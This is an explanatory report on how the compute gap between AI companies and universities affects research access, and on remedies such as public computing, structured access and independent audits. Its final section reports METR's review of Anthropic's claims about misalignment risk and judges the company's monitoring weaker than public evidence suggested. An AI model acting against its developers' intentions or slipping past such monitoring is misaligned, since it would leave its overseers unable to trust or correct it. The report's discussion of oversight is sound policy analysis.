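The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably smaller now than in the table, because Anthropic has grown quickly since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion over 2026. Anthropic also agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre,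 which has around 300,000 H100 equivalents, about half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

Meta had 86 notable models between 2014 and 2025, second to Google's 191 and ahead of OpenAI's 59, but only three in 2025. Microsoft, which had the most papers in the Epoch study, is not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for 2025.

The United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five. A model counts for a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so one model can count for several. Alibaba produced 11, just behind Google, a much stronger position than Chinese companies had in the 2023 study. But the count weights small and very large models equally, so it can't show whether Chinese companies have matched American ones in compute.

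Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does not settle this either. It covers only US-based developers so far, mainly because the researchers know that industry better. The available spending figures suggest a wide gap, at least for smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than 20 times what Z.ai spent in the year to June 2025. Stanford HAI also finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American companies do not report how much they use.

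## What industry's lead means for research access and governance

Cottier and colleagues say little about policy and recommend no particular measure. They offer their figures as an empirical basis for discussions about overseeing AI companies, and write that policymakers must account for the leading companies' capabilities and growth.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and other colleagues argue more fully that universities are losing the ability to examine the most influential AI models. As remedies, they propose public computing, open science, controlled access to companies' models and independent audits.

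### How the compute divide affects university research

Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware that researchers reported using in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. Teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as teams without one, measured by peak operations per second. About 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams, but some industry teams had no more computing power than academics did. The fivefold gap appears to be between averages, so a few very large company projects could have widened it. A chart caption in the study gives the sample as 2,333 papers, but the methods section describes a random sample of 519.

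The gap was far wider for the largest models. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns from unlabelled data) from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but they trained it with less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model.

Money explains part of the gap. Google spent as much on DeepMind as the US government allocated to academic AI research outside defence, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Besiroglu and colleagues add that universities rarely employ the engineers who keep large clusters running, and that many leading company labs belong to cloud providers or have partnerships with them. They also note that academics study a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing power.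 Some of the gap therefore reflects what academics choose to work on.

The researchers examined about 1.2 million OpenAlex papers from 2012 to 2021, in 25 subfields of machine learning, to see whether academics were moving away from subjects that need heavy computing. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest large-scale computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "parallelism". A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The fall was 2.76% in language modelling and 2.18% in machine translation.

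The word list also contains vaguer terms, such as "size", "days" and "memory", although the researchers got the same general result with other reasonable lists. A more serious problem is that the academic-only share falls whenever a professor starts writing papers with a company colleague. The figures show that universities work alone less often in these subjects, but some of the academics may still be researching them.

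Academics can also work on models that companies have already trained. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues left out papers that used BERT only as a point of comparison. They did not separate academic papers from company ones in this count, so it is better evidence of the popularity of a company's model than of a change in university research.

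### Whether companies release their code

Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether companies share less of their work. Of the 565 NeurIPS papers they sampled, 94 presented a new model, and 69 of those (73%) came with code. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with other variables, to relate code release to the share of a paper's authors who worked in industry. They controlled for the year and the number of authors.

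The coefficient for industry's share was −1.52, and e^−1.52 is about 0.22. The odds that an all-industry team released its code were therefore 0.22 times the odds for an all-academic team. Since 81.4% of all-academic teams released code, the calculation is:

Academic odds = 0.814 / (1 − 0.814) ≈ 4.38

Industry odds = 4.38 × 0.22 ≈ 0.96

Industry release rate = 0.96 / (1 + 0.96) ≈ 49%

The paper describes all-industry teams as about 32% less likely to release code, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms.

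With only 94 papers, the estimate is very imprecise. The coefficient's standard error is 0.719, which gives a 95% interval for the industry rate of roughly 19% to 80% if the academic rate is held at 81.4%. The result is also a correlation, and the regression doesn't control for a paper's topic or model size, either of which could affect both who wrote the paper and whether they released the code. The estimated odds of release also rose over the sample period, which ended in 2021.

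### From less access to less scrutiny

Companies build nearly all the largest models. They have commercial reasons to keep their best models, code and data to themselves, and they may also worry about misuse. Outsiders who cannot obtain a model or afford to build a similar one have little chance of finding its faults, so most of the testing is left to the company that wants to sell it.

Besiroglu and colleagues doubt that companies have enough reason to test their AI systems thoroughly for safety. Customers and regulators often do not understand the risks of AI, so a safer product may win few extra sales. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, fall mostly on society rather than on the developer. A company that pauses for long safety tests may also lose the advantage of being first.

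Academics are more independent than industry researchers, especially if they have tenure. "Who is leading in AI?" gives the example of a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the risks of large language models. One of its authors, who worked at Google, reportedly lost her job because of it. Academics also have more reason to publish findings that can damage a company's reputation or reveal its trade secrets.

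Companies have some advantages as testers. Finding a model's weaknesses helps them build a better product, and they can watch how it behaves with large numbers of real users. Besiroglu and colleagues accept this and regard company and academic testing as complementary, but they worry that academic testing will shrink.

### Open weights and cheap research

Universities can examine a model without training one if its developer releases it with open weights, meaning that others can download, run and modify the trained model's numerical parameters. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The senior author was from academia on 4,851 papers and from industry on 1,425. Meta's open-weight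 Llama models were the most widely used.

About 49% of the papers dealt with running finished models and 36% with adapting them. Only 13% dealt with pretraining, which used significantly more chips. The median paper used four GPUs, the processors on which most AI research runs.

That median is probably too low. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and could compare the published and self-reported numbers for 140 papers. In 46% of those papers, the authors had used more GPUs than they stated, often because they had left some experiments out. Even so, universities clearly have the resources to do a great deal of research on large models.

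More computing power may still bring more attention. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with higher total processing speed tended to produce more-cited papers, though the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which examines papers from leading language-processing conferences, argues that computing power does not guarantee influence. Hao and colleagues agree, and they note that reputation and research networks probably affect their results.

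Open weights give academics access to some large models despite the compute divide, but companies decide which models to release. Besiroglu and colleagues say that a release can also steer research towards a company's interests. When Meta published its OPT models, for example, its researchers hoped that outsiders would help make the models more robust and less biased or toxic.

### Whether computing power is the main shortage

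A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) casts doubt on the idea that computing power is what AI researchers lack most. CSET published it in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022. About two-thirds of those who completed it worked in academia.

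In a survey, 90% of researchers rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while only 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy computing power first. Researchers also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing power.

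Academics and company researchers reported similar GPU-hours for their most demanding projects. An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one that is several times faster, so this result could still be consistent with the fivefold gap at NeurIPS. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower GPUs. More academics than company researchers said their needs had grown faster than their access.

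The survey has other limits as an answer to Besiroglu and colleagues. It started from a list of about 31,000 researchers, and fewer than 2% of that number responded. Almost all the answers came before ChatGPT made large language models a central subject of AI research. Asking about completed projects may also hide a shortage, because someone with four GPUs is unlikely to begin a project that needs 4,000. The respondents who used the most computing power, whose work is closest to the large models at issue, were the most worried about getting enough.

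According to newer figures, most universities have modest resources. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The gap between universities is also growing. At US departments that award computing PhDs, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed.

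This evidence suggests that a lack of computing power does not stop most AI research but prevents academics from building and fully testing models like the companies' largest. More public computing would help them do this only if universities also had the people to use it.

### Public computing programmes

Besiroglu and colleagues want governments to give academics computing power for work that companies are likely to neglect. Their examples are research on how large models work, on safety and security, on models for unprofitable needs such as neglected tropical diseases, and on risky new ideas.

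Governments are far behind companies in AI computing power. Companies owned about 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025.

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models from public bodies and companies. By September 2026, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The foundation counts more than 25 private-sector partners, and GovExec (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. The programme could make academics less dependent on companies, but it relies partly on those companies' contributions.

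NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. It has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead. According to GrantExec's summary of the call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award covers management and coordination but not research or new hardware. The service's computing must therefore come from elsewhere. Earlier proposals for the full resource came to $2.25 billion, according to Gelles and colleagues. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had not authorised a full-scale version when NSF invited bids in September 2025.

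NSF has also started a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, initially ten, according to Bennet (2026) in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. Wider distribution matters because, as Allen and Taufer report, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on existing national systems between 2014 and 2023. CSET had warned that public computing could widen existing inequalities in this way.

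The UK owns more of the computing power it offers. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Researchers, small firms and start-ups can use it for free, according to DSIT (2026), the government's technology department at the time. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two-fifths of all users said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

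Capacity met demand during the period that London Economics studied, but signs of a shortage have since appeared as the government gives more start-ups access. Existing supercomputers also fall behind as faster ones are built. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI dropped from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

The government has promised to make AIRR 20 times larger by 2030. It has set aside more than £1 billion for this, and in 2026 the prime minister announced £750 million for a new machine, according to the UK government's call for a host site. It is hard to judge whether this will be enough. Salmon cites a forecast by another consultancy, Technopolis, that demand will grow from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure equals about four million H100 chips running all year, more than twice what Epoch AI estimates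 OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That seems far too high for the UK, so the forecast is a poor guide to how much AIRR needs.

The European Union plans seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres costing about €30 billion in total. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the plan to EU leaders in November 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. She presented it as part of a push for technological sovereignty, which is a broader aim than helping universities.

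### Open science and structured access

Public money can also pay for models that anyone may study. Besiroglu and colleagues point to BigScience, an international project that built the open language model BLOOM with support from a French public computing organisation. They recommend more such projects, especially where companies see little profit.

Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Outsiders can still test a model if they have its weights, but without the code they cannot easily check how it was trained or repeat the process. The Stanford figure is not comparable with the 73% release rate at NeurIPS, because the NeurIPS sample consisted of conference papers, while the notable models come mostly from companies.

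Conferences could easily improve the record on GPUs by requiring authors to disclose their computing resources. Hao and colleagues found that conferences with this requirement tended to get more complete information.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend structured access for models that companies will not publish. This lets outsiders study a model under controlled conditions without giving them its weights. OpenAI ran such a programme for academics with GPT-3, and Meta did so with its largest OPT model. It is hard to decide who should get access and what they may do. Tight limits can make serious research impossible, while loose ones can expose trade secrets or allow misuse. Structured access could also deepen the inequalities it is meant to reduce if companies favour well-known universities.

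Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that NAIRR could set a common standard for access to closed models. NSF and Bruch each list duties of the new NAIRR operations centre, including connecting providers, running a national portal and training users, but neither list includes setting such a standard.

### Independent audits

Besiroglu and colleagues expected academic scrutiny to shrink, so they also proposed that outside specialists audit developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. They asked only for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund these audits. With SB 315, signed in July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

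A recent review of Anthropic shows how much access can change an outsider's judgement. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

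METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An academic with only the published report could not have found this out, however much computing power the university had.

Academic research could fill a gap that audits leave. Auditors check a developer's claims, while academics can choose their own questions and let others repeat their tests. Until the Illinois requirement begins in 2028, outside reviewers who need confidential evidence will depend largely on companies being willing to share it.
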